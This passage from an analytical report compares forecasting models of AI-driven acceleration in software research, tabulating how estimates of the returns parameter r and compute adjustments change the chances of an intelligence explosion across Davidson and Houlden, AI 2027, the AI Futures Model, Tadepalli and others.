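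Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 0.75 to adjust for compute. Changing this multiplier shows how the adjustment compares with the evidence on ideas. Their model gives labour and computing power equal weight, so if the two had grown at the same rate in the past, the multiplier would be 0.5. Ho and Whitfill's correction would make it 0.33.

| Change to the chain | Median r | Chance that r exceeds one |
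|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| No cut for worsening returns | 1.7 | 74% |
| Cut for worsening returns doubled | 0.7 | 34% |
| Compute multiplier of 0.5 | 0.8 | 39% |
| Compute multiplier of 0.33 | 0.5 | 21% |

Replacing the compute adjustment with Ho and Whitfill's lowers the chance by 37 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the cut for worsening returns. This still assumes that σ is 1. A modeller who thought σ was lower would have reason to doubt lasting acceleration even without evidence about whether ideas are getting harder to find.

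### How other takeoff models set returns

Davidson's earlier model (2023) covers a longer period and more kinds of progress. It splits AI research into many tasks, which AI takes over gradually, and it includes hardware research and growing spending on chips, so returns to software research are only one of several influences on its results. It originally predicted artificial general intelligence around 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating it for faster growth in computing power and algorithms moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This change shows how much the model's forecasts depend on inputs other than r.

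*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, used a different method. It estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI capability to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. It also used a value for r, which the forecasters inferred from their own guess about how long the first of these steps would take, not from data on growth in research and software. AI Futures Project, which includes those forecasters, now describes that value as "crudely estimated".

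In December 2025 the group replaced this with a model based on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Three estimates determine whether improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than a typical researcher's, how quickly AI systems improve at taste, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The group reports that most of the change from *AI 2027* came from the second estimate, which it based on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other skills.

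The group reports how long each doubling of AI's boost to research speed takes compared with the last. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, that boost grows as A^p, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This allows a rough comparison of r across the models.

| Model | Each doubling of research speed, compared with the last | Approximate r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
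| *AI 2027* | 0.7 times as long | 2.1 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.89 times as long | 1.2 | 58% |
| AI Futures Model | 1.2 times as long | 0.8 | 38% |

In 17% of the new model's simulations, acceleration is at least as strong as in the middle case of *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden's distribution gives about a 25% chance of an r that high. The models differ on which outcome is most likely, but each gives a substantial probability to the other's most likely outcome.

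A fast takeoff can still happen in the AI Futures Model when the median r is below one, because growing computing power and better coding also speed up progress. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland raises this to 30% to allow for factors outside the model, such as the automation of chip production.

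Diminishing returns had more effect on the group's forecast of when coding would be fully automated. In the *AI 2027* version, the group had accidentally assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find, so a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research made the forecast date about two years later.

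Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical, and doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That is about a year of AI progress at recent rates. With the median initial speed-up, a company might make that much progress in two or three months and then slow down.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after software has improved by just under two orders of magnitude, a sixth of the distance to its ceiling, and progress slows from then on. They predict an explosion lasting several orders of magnitude mainly because progress would remain much faster than today's long after it stopped accelerating.

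### Models from 2026

In Tadepalli's model, last revised in October 2026, AI software is very close to the threshold of one. He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86, and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His second condition concerns how fast AI takes over tasks that only humans could do. The estimate for it is 3.45, well above one, although the interval again includes values below one. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development.

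Tadepalli also calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He cites Bloom and colleagues to explain why improvements get harder, but makes no separate deduction for evidence from other fields.

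His model also leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and computing power grew at 1.15 a year. Dividing his efficiency growth figure by that rate, instead of by staff growth alone, would give an r of 0.8, even before any correction for a fixed stock of chips.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI research reaches self-sustaining acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. This threshold assumes an r of 1 and is inversely proportional to r, so it would be about 13% with an r of 1.2 and 22% with an r of 0.7. With an r of 1.7 it would be about 9%, which matches the paper's generous estimate of the current gain, based on a survey of engineers. Depending on r, the same survey results could therefore mean that AI research is well short of self-sustaining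 acceleration or on the verge of it.

The paper also shows how progress could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to cause this alone. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. In the paper's extended model, acceleration requires only that the contributions from software and from these economic loops add up to more than one. If software contributed 0.7, the economic loops would need to contribute more than 0.3. They would work more slowly than the software loop because building chips and data centres takes time.

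Ord argues that even an accurate measurement of current returns would be limited evidence about what happens later, because returns can rise or fall as AI improves. Near the threshold, small differences in returns also lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Ord therefore recommends tracking how long it takes to build and train each new generation, and how far companies could shorten that time. He also notes that progress can become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.
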